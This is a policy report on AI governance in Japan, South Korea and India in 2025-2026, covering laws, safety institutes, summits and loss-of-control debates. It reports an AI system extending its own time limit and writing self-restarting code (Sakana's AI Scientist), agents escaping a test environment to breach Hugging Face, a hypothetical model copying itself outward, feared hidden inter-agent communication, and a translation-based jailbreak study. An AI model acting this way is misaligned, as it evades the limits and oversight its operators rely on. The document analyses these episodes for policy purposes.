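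Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies that promised to take part. Seven are Japanese: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. The others include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The OECD first published 19 reports and had published 25 by the end of the round, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A second version of the questionnaire is meant to attract a wider range of organisations, and reports that arrived by 1 September 2026 will inform the next review.

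These reports make companies easier to compare, but the scheme relies on self-reporting, and the OECD cannot fine a company for a false answer. A telecoms company that adapts other firms' models can submit a report as easily as a frontier laboratory, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how much the scheme covers.

### What the Japanese state may ask of companies

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The Government of Japan's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* states that Japan aims to become "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI".

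Under the law itself, the Government of Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), businesses should try to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries. They also "must cooperate" with government measures. The government, for its part, has three main tools:

1. **Guidelines.** Article 13 tells it to issue guidelines in keeping with international norms.
2. **Study and advice.** Under Article 16 it collects information, analyses cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and gives companies guidance.
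3. **Requests for help.** The AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the prime minister and the whole cabinet, may ask a company for cooperation when it finds this "particularly necessary".

The Act contains no compute threshold, fine or duty to notify. The risks it names are that AI developed or used for a wrong purpose or by an inappropriate method could lead to crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and other harm to people's daily lives.

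Suppose a company in Tokyo finds during testing that its model has copied itself to an outside server. The Act does not require the company to tell anyone. If officials hear about it, they can ask for an explanation, and the company has a legal duty to cooperate. If it refuses, the government can give it advice. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* says the government may also publish the name of a company that violates its obligations. Article 16 does not mention publishing names, but it allows the government to provide information and take "other necessary measures".

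Japan deliberately left penalties out of the Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* attributes this to "agile governance", the Japanese government's view that rigid rules written in advance soon become obsolete in fields like AI and may hinder innovation. Officials also believed that Japan's problem was too little AI. In its first plan under the Act, the government complained that people did not yet use AI much in daily life and that investment lagged behind even some smaller economies.

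Japan's use of guidance without penalties works better with Japanese companies than with foreign ones. Japanese companies often follow official guidance voluntarily, partly because they deal with the same ministries for years. AI laboratories in California have less reason to comply, and they are more likely than Japanese companies to build models that might escape human control.

Japan's guidelines for business, which two ministries first published in April 2024, do mention advanced AI. According to AIST (2025), a national research institute, they tell companies that work with advanced AI to follow the Hiroshima guiding principles, the companion text to the code of conduct. A Japanese developer therefore has to go from the statute to the guidelines and then to the G7 texts to find a mention of self-replication, and all of those texts are voluntary. Version 1.2 of the guidelines, published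 on 31 March 2026, was the first to cover AI agents explicitly, according to the Japanese company TIMEWELL.

### Two Basic Plans in seven months

The Act requires the government to write a Basic Plan for AI. The cabinet approved the first plan, the Government of Japan's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), on 23 December 2025. The plan was supposed to last about a year. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company restricted access to it. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reported in June that officials had drafted a revision with Mythos and similar models in mind. The cabinet approved the second plan on 14 July, according to MLex (2026).

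The table compares the first plan with the Government of Japan's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026).

| Subject | First plan, December 2025 | Second plan, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | A promising new technology | A matter "directly linked to national strength" |
| Technical risks | Misjudgments, hallucinations, inappropriate outputs | Large-scale failures from chains of malfunctions |
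| Social risks | Bias, crime, dependence, privacy, disinformation | Unclear responsibility, effects on employment |
| National security risks | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks that AI carries out autonomously |
| Safety institute | Double its staff | Also evaluate frontier models for threats to national security |
| The AI Promotion Act | Issue guidelines and study problems under it | Review the Act itself "proactively and continuously" |

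The first plan's list of risks does not include loss of control. The second includes a similar risk, that a chain of malfunctions among agents could leave people unable to stop them, at least for a while. The government also wants developers to build control functions into their designs. Like China's guidelines on agents, this approach treats control as an engineering problem. The risks listed in the governance chapter do not include a system that resists correction or seeks power.

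The second plan is much more specific about cyberattacks. Under a package named Project YATA-Shield, the government warns operators of critical infrastructure and introduces measures first in fields such as finance, then in others. It also plans to use frontier AI to search its own important systems for weaknesses before an attacker does.

Japan needs access to the best models, which are American, so its government promises closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers, while warning against "excessive dependence on any particular country or company". Imposing heavy legal duties on a foreign laboratory while asking it for early access to its models would be difficult, although the government does not give this as a reason for avoiding penalties.

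The promise to review the Act could lead to binding rules, but it sets no date and does not commit the government to any particular change.

### Japan's safety institute

Japan decided to create an AI Safety Institute after the Bletchley summit and opened it in February 2024. In its first year the institute published guides to evaluating AI systems and to adversarial testing. It belongs to an international network of such institutes and exchanges views with its American and British counterparts.

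The second plan gives the institute a longer list of jobs, which are to evaluate the hacking ability of frontier models, collect reports of incidents and vulnerabilities from other countries, write guidelines on AI agents, and help share information in a crisis. The government also wants a procedure for incorporating the institute's findings into other ministries' rules. This could matter a good deal because there is no regulator for frontier AI.

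In December 2025 Japan's government promised to roughly double the staff of its AI safety institute immediately. Its benchmark was Britain's institute, which has about 200 people and had an initial budget of about £100 million. The plan doesn't commit Japan to reaching 200 staff, though some commentary presents that number as the target.

The AI Promotion Act doesn't mention the institute. The institute has no more power than its British counterpart to make a developer provide an unreleased model.

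### How Japanese companies have argued

The strongest demand for a law came in April 2024, when the telecoms group NTT and the publisher of the *Yomiuri Shimbun* newspaper warned in a joint proposal that unrestrained AI could, in the worst case, cause democracy and social order to collapse and lead to war. They called for laws with enforcement powers to protect elections and national security. Their main concerns were disinformation and the erosion of trust, so the proposal has little to do with the risk of a model escaping control. Japan's parliament still passed a law without penalties the following year.

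SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, told shareholders in June 2024 that he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence, which he expected within about ten years. SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors, so it has a financial interest in rapid AI progress.

Preferred Networks, which builds Japanese-language models, joined SoftBank and NTT in promising to report under the Hiroshima code. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that automates scientific research, is not on Digital Policy Alert's list, but it has published one of the more useful early examples of a control problem. Its 2024 paper, *The AI Scientist*, describes a system that ran its own experiments. When an experiment took too long, the system sometimes tried to extend the time limit in the code rather than make the experiment faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept restarting itself. Sakana recommended isolating such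 systems from the rest of the computer. These episodes show a model working around a human limit because the limit interfered with its task, though the system was weak by 2026 standards and nothing in the episodes suggests a wish for power.

### South Korea's safety duty

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. The Act and its enforcement decree, which supplies the technical details, took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

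Officials called South Korea's safety duty for frontier AI a world first, Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. That is true only among individual countries, because the EU's duties for providers of models with systemic risk had already begun in August 2025.

The Act regulates three kinds of AI. Providers of generative AI must disclose its use. Operators of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, must manage risks and provide for human oversight. Operators of "high-performance" AI must meet the safety duty in Article 32. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that one system can fall under both the high-impact and high-performance rules.

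Article 32 is similar to the EU's Article 55 but less detailed. According to *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026), a ZDNet Korea report, an operator must identify, assess and reduce risks while it develops and runs the system, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and then submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

These duties apply only if a system meets all three conditions in the decree:

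1. The cumulative compute used to train it is at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. It uses the most advanced AI technology.
3. It may have a broad and serious effect on human life, physical safety or basic rights.

Many summaries give only the first condition, the compute threshold. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), for example, describes systems at or above 10²⁶ FLOP as high-performance AI. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* confirms that the threshold comes with conditions on technology and risk. The third condition, on risk, is broad enough to cover human extinction, although it mentions neither extinction nor loss of control.

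South Korea's threshold is ten times the EU's, but the more important difference is that the European Commission can designate a model below its threshold. In South Korea, the duty applies only to models that meet all three conditions, so a model below the threshold is exempt however dangerous it is. A model above the threshold is also exempt if it fails either of the other two conditions.

A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach South Korea's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. A sparse model that uses 32 billion would need about 520 trillion. Efficient Chinese open-weight models are therefore likely to stay well below that threshold, even though Koreans can download and run them.

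*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the American think tank ITIF, called the compute threshold blunt and favored performance-based oversight. The two extra conditions partly address the complaint that a threshold based on compute alone would cover harmless models.

### Whether any model qualifies

In September 2025 the ministry said that no model in South Korea or abroad met the compute threshold, but that it expected some to do so soon, according to The Asia Business Daily. This was debatable, because Epoch AI had estimated that xAI used several times 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 3, released that February. Developers seldom publish how much compute they use, so this estimate could be too high, and the ministry may have counted only models whose figures it could confirm.

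김's account of the duty in November 2026 does not name any model or company that has to comply with it. A model that crosses 10²⁶ FLOP must also be judged to meet two other conditions before the duty applies. Based on public information, at least one American model has probably passed the compute threshold, but no model is publicly known to have met all three conditions.

### Small fines and a year of grace

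The Act limits administrative fines to 30 million won, about $22,000. If an operator neglects Article 32, the ministry can fine it only for disobeying a subsequent order to stop or correct the violation. The ministry can also fine an operator for failing to tell users about generative AI or failing to appoint a required representative in South Korea.

Korea's maximum fine is trivial for a large AI laboratory. The EU's maximum is at least €15 million, several hundred times as much. A Korean order could still hurt a company that wanted government contracts or feared bad publicity, and the duty to appoint a representative at least gives officials someone to contact. DLA Piper notes that the ministry can also investigate the facts of a case.

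The South Korean government announced a grace period of at least one year, during which it would neither open investigations nor impose sanctions, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. It offered companies a help desk instead and said it might extend the period. The Hugging Face breach therefore happened while the Korean safety duty was in force but the government was not yet enforcing it.

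Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* reports that the ministry designed the decree to prioritize promoting AI and reduce the burden of compliance. The grace period fits that aim, and it also gave the ministry the time it needed to work out what the new law's terms meant. In September 2026, the ministry was revising its guidelines on which systems count as high-impact, according to the newspaper Seoul Shinmun.

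Two months later, 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reported continuing confusion over who owed which duties. Critics also said the Act lacked procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident. Guidelines on high-impact AI would not solve this problem, because an agent can cause serious damage outside the sectors the Act lists.

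### Naver's framework and the other Korean companies

Naver, which runs South Korea's leading search engine, published its *AI Safety Framework* in June 2024, a month after promising to do so at the Seoul summit. The framework covers two kinds of risk, loss of control and misuse, and addresses the first more directly than the Korean statute does. Naver describes loss of control as people no longer being able to influence AI systems, and the outcome it wants to avoid is the severe disempowerment of humanity.

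The company promised to evaluate its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. It sorts systems by purpose and by how strongly they need safeguards. Depending on the category, it releases a system with monitoring, restricts access to it, or withholds it.

A fixed schedule is a good idea because it keeps a company from delaying an evaluation when a launch is near. The sixfold rule is harder to apply because the result depends on which measure Naver chooses. A model that already answers 90% of a test's questions correctly, for example, cannot become six times better on that test. The framework also gives much less detail than the EU's Code of Practice about what evidence would show that a system was safe. Still, Naver is not at the frontier and had no legal duty to write about loss of control.

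Kakao, which runs South Korea's main messaging app, announced an AI safety initiative in October 2024. Samsung and SK sell the memory chips that AI data centres need and agreed in October 2025 to supply OpenAI's Stargate project, so a slowdown in frontier AI development would reduce their sales. In August 2025, the government chose five teams to build national AI models, including LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Naver's cloud company.

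The government shares goals with these companies, and two of its senior officials came from them. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, used to lead LG AI Research. Ha Jung-woo, who became the standing vice chairman of the president's AI strategy council in August 2026, previously led AI research at Naver. Their experience may help them judge technical claims, but it may also make them sympathetic to the industry's wish for light rules.

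American groups objected to parts of the Korean law other than Article 32. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, asked the ministry to change the rules on transparency, high-impact AI and impact assessments (CCIA, 2025). Those rules affect many ordinary products, while Article 32 applies to almost no companies.

### Sovereign AI after Mythos

The cyber-capable models of 2026 gave South Korea another reason to build its own AI. In June, the United States restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The restriction did not last, but Ha warned that such controls could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). By July, South Korea was racing to build its own model for defending critical infrastructure, according to *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026).

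In this position, South Korea faces two risks from a foreign model. Somebody may use it to attack Korean networks, or Washington may deny Korean defenders access to it. A domestic model helps with both, but it does little to protect the country if a foreign developer loses control of its system. It also adds another developer that might lose control of its own models.

Bae has ruled out slowing AI development but has called for brakes that work, according to 박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*. The ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure in 2027 and less than 30 billion on safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1. Lee Ju-hee, a National Assembly member from the ruling Democratic Party, opposed this imbalance and obtained the figures, which 박 (2026) published in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* amid calls for more safety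 funding.

The ratio exaggerates the neglect somewhat, because chips are expensive and safety testing mostly requires skilled people. But 30 billion won is less than a fifth of the British institute's initial budget, as reported in Japan's plan. South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024, is supposed to build a national system for evaluating AI, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, written after a visit.

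Most of the new money is for a frontier model that can compete with the leading Chinese open models. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) puts the state's equity investment at 4.7 trillion won, including 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Private investors have to match the state's investment.

Those chips could be used to train a Korean model that reaches the country's compute threshold. If each sustained 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, a cautious assumption for that generation of chip, 10,000 of them would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. The first Korean developer subject to Article 32 might then be partly state-owned, and it would submit its safety results to the ministry that organised the project.

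## India and the summits in Paris and New Delhi, 2025 and 2026

India, unlike Japan and South Korea, has no general AI law, and until mid-2026 its government said it didn't need one. It has had more influence through the international AI summits. India co-chaired the one in Paris in February 2025 and hosted the next in New Delhi a year later. The summits had begun with a focus on the dangers of frontier models, but by then they were mostly about helping more people use AI.

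### The Paris summit

Britain had called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit. France named its own the AI Action Summit and brought together participants from more than 100 countries on 10 and 11 February 2025. The governments' text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), covers only civilian uses of AI. (The Paris Call of November 2026 is a separate text.)

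The governments set six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without excessive market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability, and international cooperation. The second priority lists "safe" among several adjectives, including "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". The governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and noted the companies' commitments. Ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk ready for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains none.

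China, India, Japan and South Korea signed. Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union, while Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gives 61 countries plus the same two bodies. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports 64 signatories. The totals probably differ because some governments signed late.

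The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, for nearly opposite reasons. The US government did not explain its refusal in detail, but Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit made its general objection clear. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. The British government said it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security.

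Britain's second complaint is slightly odd, because the earlier summits, including Britain's own, were also limited to civilian uses. British officials may have been thinking of civilian models that terrorists or hostile states could exploit, which the Bletchley Declaration had covered. Some critics suspected that Britain simply wanted to stay close to Washington, which the government denied.

The Paris summit disappointed safety researchers. Yoshua Bengio's first International AI Safety Report had come out less than two weeks earlier so that governments could discuss it there. Bengio said the summit had missed the chance to take the risks seriously. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also called it a missed opportunity and argued that governments were moving too slowly for a technology that might soon match a country of highly intelligent people.

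Critics were right about the text of the Paris statement, which made almost no demands of anyone who builds frontier models. But the broader agenda had one advantage, because China signed after staying out of both government texts at Seoul.

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, spoke in Paris about jobs and poorer countries' access to AI. He also mentioned the worry that machines will become more intelligent than people, and answered that only humans hold the key to their own future. That answer assumes people will stay in control, which researchers who worry about extinction dispute.

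### India's guidelines

In November 2025 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published its main statement of AI policy, the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. A committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, wrote it after an earlier draft drew more than 2,500 comments. The committee took seven principles, which it calls sutras, from a report on AI in finance written for India's central bank.

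| Principle | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
| Trust is the foundation | Confidence in the technology, its makers, its supervisors and its users |
| People first | Human oversight, with people keeping final control "as far as possible" |
| Innovation over restraint | Responsible innovation ahead of caution, if all else is equal |
| Fairness and equity | Testing for bias, and benefits for marginalised groups |
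| Accountability | Responsibility that depends on a company's role, the risk and the care it took |
| Understandable by design | Explanations for users and regulators, where technically feasible |
| Safety, resilience and sustainability | Safeguards, early warnings and a preference for smaller models |

Under the third principle, which is the most distinctive, a regulator who is unsure whether a new system is dangerous should normally let it go ahead. This is sensible for a crop-advice app, which the developer can fix after a mistake, but much less sensible for a system that might cause irreversible harm. The phrase "all other things being equal" leaves room for an exception for such systems, though the committee doesn't state it explicitly.

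The committee concluded that "at this stage, a separate law to regulate AI is not needed". It reasoned that existing laws cover many of the harms. For example, the criminal code and the Information Technology Act of 2000 apply to a deepfake that impersonates someone, and the data protection law applies to a company that trains a model on personal data without consent. Where a law has a gap, the committee prefers to amend it. It worried, for instance, that people could use AI models that read medical scans to find out the sex of a foetus and abort girls, so it recommended reviewing the law against sex selection.

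It also advised regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless necessary. In March 2024, MeitY had told platforms to get government permission before releasing unreliable or undertested models, but it dropped the demand within two weeks after start-ups protested.

In December 2025, the Press Information Bureau (2025), which publishes government announcements, said that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". But the guidelines are voluntary, and in practice any ban has to come from the regulator of a particular sector, such as the central bank for lending software. No Indian regulator is responsible for frontier models specifically.

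India's government has been quicker to impose binding rules on companies where the harm is already visible. In February 2026 it amended its internet rules to require labels on AI-generated content and to shorten the deadline for platforms to remove unlawful material, in most cases from 36 hours to three.

### What the guidelines say about loss of control

The committee named loss of control as one of six kinds of AI risk, alongside malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. It used "systemic risks" to mean market concentration and geopolitical disruption, a meaning quite different from the EU's. It warned that loss of control "could disrupt public order and safety".

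The committee explained briefly that AI systems can develop in ways that are hard to predict, so people need some means of reviewing and overriding them at critical decision points. For high-speed share trading, where a person would be too slow, it suggested circuit breakers and automatic limits. It wanted critical sectors to monitor and test their systems regularly and to keep audit trails. One of its formal recommendations is to "require human oversight" in sensitive sectors, which is firmer than most of the document.

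In a separate passage on future risks, the committee warns that advanced systems might invent hidden ways of communicating with each other and cooperate in ways that lead to a "disruptive loss of control". This is closer to what safety researchers fear, though the committee doesn't mention extinction. Its remedies are again audit trails, monitoring and human approval. Like those in China's guidelines on agents and Japan's second plan, they suit systems that merely malfunction.

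The demand for evidence may matter more than the wording. The committee wants India to assess risk on the basis of "empirical evidence of harm", partly from a national database of AI incidents, and tells regulators to prioritize "real and present harm". Such a database should be good for finding a biased recruitment tool that has already rejected thousands of women, but it will contain warnings of a far larger disaster only if companies report near misses.

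The document is inconsistent on that last point. The main text uses an OECD definition under which an incident has to lead to harm. The glossary also counts a system that behaves unpredictably and could cause harm, which would include an agent that tried to escape a test and failed. Reporting would be voluntary and free of penalties, so a company could choose the narrower definition.

### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

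The Indian government announced an AI safety institute in January 2025. It has a central office and a network of partner institutions that do much of the research. Its early projects dealt with bias, privacy, explaining a model's decisions and removing the influence of specific data from trained models.

The committee wanted the institute to test AI systems, draft standards, advise regulators and represent India in the international network of such institutes. Like its British and Japanese counterparts, the institute needs a developer's consent to test a model. Britain's institute gets consent partly because it has specialist staff and works with American agencies, and India's has less to offer developers.

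Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) appeared in October 2026, almost two years after the government had announced such an institute. The opinion article defines these institutes as bodies that test models for risk and develop the science of measuring it. A network that mostly funds research on bias and privacy would hardly meet that definition.

### The New Delhi summit

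The AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 21 February 2026 and was the first in the series to be held in a developing country. Singh, in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the Carnegie Endowment, traces how the summits' focus moved from existential risk at Bletchley to "diffusion, adoption, and development outcomes" in New Delhi. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put investment pledges at $200 billion, and India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, claimed more than $250 billion for infrastructure alone.

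The governments organised their declaration around seven themes, including skills, access to computing power, science, economic growth and energy efficiency. NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* prints the text, which opens with the belief that AI's promise is "best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity".

Safety comes under the theme of secure and trusted AI. The governments agreed that public trust depends on security and reliability, and that it is important to better understand the security aspects of AI. They pointed to voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions, and policies that allow innovation while protecting the public interest. They also noted the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of testing tools and benchmarks. The passage does not mention loss of control, catastrophic harm or testing before release, all of which governments had discussed at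 Seoul.

The New Delhi Declaration was mild enough to attract broad support, including from the United States, China, the EU and Britain (Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). The state broadcaster's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and international organisations as endorsers. Within days, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* lists 91 endorsers.

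The United States signed, but Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told the summit that his country totally rejected global governance of AI. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes these positions as compatible, since Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal international bodies. It adds that American officials used the summit to promote their country's chips, cloud services and models.

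The people who raised extinction risk were mostly guests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that governments letting companies race towards superintelligence were allowing them to play Russian roulette with everyone's lives. Sam Altman of OpenAI repeated his 2023 proposal for an AI agency like the one for nuclear energy. The declaration included neither idea.

**The companies' promises.** Frontier developers and several Indian companies also agreed to the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Despite the name, these have little in common with the commitments from Seoul. According to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*, the companies promised two things:

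1. To improve the understanding of how people really use AI, so that governments can make better policy on jobs and other issues.
2. To strengthen the evaluation of models in more languages and local contexts.

The first promise means sharing usage statistics without personal details. A labour ministry could learn from them, for example, that accountants in Pune hand over half their routine work to a chatbot, before this shows up in employment figures. Neither promise includes a risk threshold or a condition under which a company would stop.

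The second promise could still help with misuse. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For 79% of the requests, at least one translation got past the model's safeguards. GPT-4 is an old model, and developers have worked on the problem since, but a company that tests refusals only in English would not know whether it had solved it. The commitments cover tests of how well models work across languages, and each company decides whether those tests include dangerous requests.

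### India's case for putting other things first

Indian officials don't dispute that AI is risky, but they have different priorities, which reflect more than a wish to attract investment. A few foreign companies control most of the computing power and the best models, as the secretary of MeitY, S. Krishnan, complained in the foreword to the guidelines. A farmer who speaks only Bhojpuri gets little from a chatbot that works best in English. India's software and outsourcing industry employs more than five million people, and AI agents are learning to do much of their work. Women are already the main victims of sexual deepfakes.

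A government with limited money and few specialists can at least act on these problems. It can subsidise computing power, collect speech data and order a platform to take down a video, but it can't correct the goals of a model in California. There is also some resentment at being asked to worry on behalf of others, because rich countries built the frontier systems and poorer ones could face restrictions on the technology before they have benefited much from it.

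In September 2026, after a new round of warnings from American laboratories, officials at India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology responded to calls for a pause. They told the Press Trust of India that India had no reason to pause its research because "We are not at the frontier end of it". Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) also quotes them as saying that India had never necessarily intended to build frontier models.

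This answer is right about India's own research, since pausing a Marathi speech model would do nothing to reduce extinction risk. But it doesn't address what India should ask of other countries.

### The reply

If a frontier system escaped control and killed everyone, Indians would die too, without having had a vote on whether to build it. A country without frontier laboratories therefore has the same stake in their safety as the country that hosts them, but less profit to offset the risk. The Hindustan Times article makes a milder version of this argument, warning that if India waits, "others will define what AI safety means for the developing world".

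India has about 1.45 billion people. If the chance of extinction from AI over the next decade were one in a thousand, far below Carlsmith's estimate for 2070, expected deaths in India would be 1.45 million. Road accidents kill about 170,000 Indians a year, or 1.7 million in a decade. Measured by expected deaths, a danger that officials treat as remote would be about as serious as road accidents, even without counting the generations who would never be born.

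Sceptics can object that nobody knows whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in ten million, and at one in ten million the expected loss falls to 145 lives. They can also say that India should focus on how much it can reduce the risk. If Indian policy could cut a one-in-a-thousand risk by a hundredth, it would save 14,500 lives in expectation, but better roads might well save more for the same effort.

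The disagreement is partly about influence, and India's officials may be underrating theirs. India is one of the largest markets for American chatbots; Altman said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users there. Like India, the EU has no leading laboratory, but it requires companies to meet safety duties to enter its market. India could ask for the same model reports that companies already write for the EU, which would take them little extra work. It could also use its standing among developing countries to ask for incident reports and a place in joint testing, neither of which would take resources from language models or jobs.

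Some of the same work addresses both present and future harms from AI, so the choice between them is less sharp than it sounds in speeches. For example, an office that can test whether an AI agent could break into a bank would also be useful against ordinary criminals.

### What Indian companies want

**Sarvam AI**, a start-up in Bengaluru, builds models for Indian languages. The government chose it in April 2025 to develop a national model, and Sarvam later joined the New Delhi commitments. The government's scheme can cover up to 25% of such developers' computing costs, with 60% of the support given in exchange for equity. As in South Korea, the government may end up owning part of a company it later has to regulate.

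At the summit, Sarvam presented a sparse model with 105 billion parameters. The model is unlikely to have reached the EU's compute threshold, so strict duties for frontier developers would probably not apply to Sarvam for now. Sarvam's case for more support rests on language and independence from foreign suppliers.

Reliance, the conglomerate controlled by Mukesh Ambani, wants to supply AI as cheaply as its phone company Jio supplied mobile data. Ambani told the summit that India could not afford to rent intelligence, and promised to invest 10 trillion rupees, about $110 billion, over seven years. But Reliance works with Google and Meta, so much of the AI it sells will be American for now.

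Indian ministers worry about job losses that AI may cause. TCS, India's largest software services company, announced in 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs. It also earns money from AI, because OpenAI is a customer for its new data centres.

**Infosys**, its rival, announced a partnership with Anthropic during the summit to build AI agents for telecoms and other regulated industries. Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani has long argued that India should leave the race for ever-larger models to Silicon Valley and concentrate on putting AI to use. In 2025 the company released free tools for checking AI systems for bias, privacy leaks and security flaws, the problems that banks ask their software suppliers about.

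All four companies gain from fast adoption, and two of them now sell services to, or together with, the American laboratories whose leaders warn about extinction. A slowdown in frontier AI development would not necessarily hurt them, since they could spend years putting existing models to use. Their interests closely match the government's position, so industry puts little pressure on it to take loss of control more seriously.

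### The turn towards a law

The government began to change its mind about legislation in 2026. In June, Vaishnaw said there was "a requirement for a new law" because the world of AI was so different from the world of 2000, when India passed its IT Act, according to exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw*. On 9 July, Krishnan announced that officials would consult interested groups and begin drafting, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

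By September, discussion in India had shifted to AI agents that act outside their instructions. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) describes a renewed debate over binding oversight and independent testing. MeitY officials said that companies already had to report such events as cybersecurity incidents, and that the ministry was tightening the deadline and content requirements for these reports. The reports would help if a runaway agent attacked an Indian hospital, but the government would probably not learn through them of an agent that escaped during a test abroad and did no damage in India.

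On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, focused on safety and deepfakes, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later he said that the risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law (Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026)). According to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), Vaishnaw also urged the leading AI countries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology, but he did not explain the government's change of position or give any draft duties for companies.

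The ministry did not publish the consultation paper within the month. On 6 December it attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Officials may be adding rules for frontier models that they had not planned in October, or they may only want more time. Until India passes a law, a foreign developer can offer its most capable model there without showing any Indian authority that people can control it.

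## September 2026: extinction warnings from American labs and the replies from Europe and Asia

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the leading AI companies to slow down. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him within nine hours. Four days later, the president of the European Commission adopted his phrase "pace the frontier". China's government rejected a slowdown, and South Korea's science minister and Indian officials did not want their own countries to slow down.

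### A resignation from Anthropic

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The breach made loss of control harder to dismiss, but a resignation brought extinction risk back into the news.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reports that his first post had reached about 172 million views.

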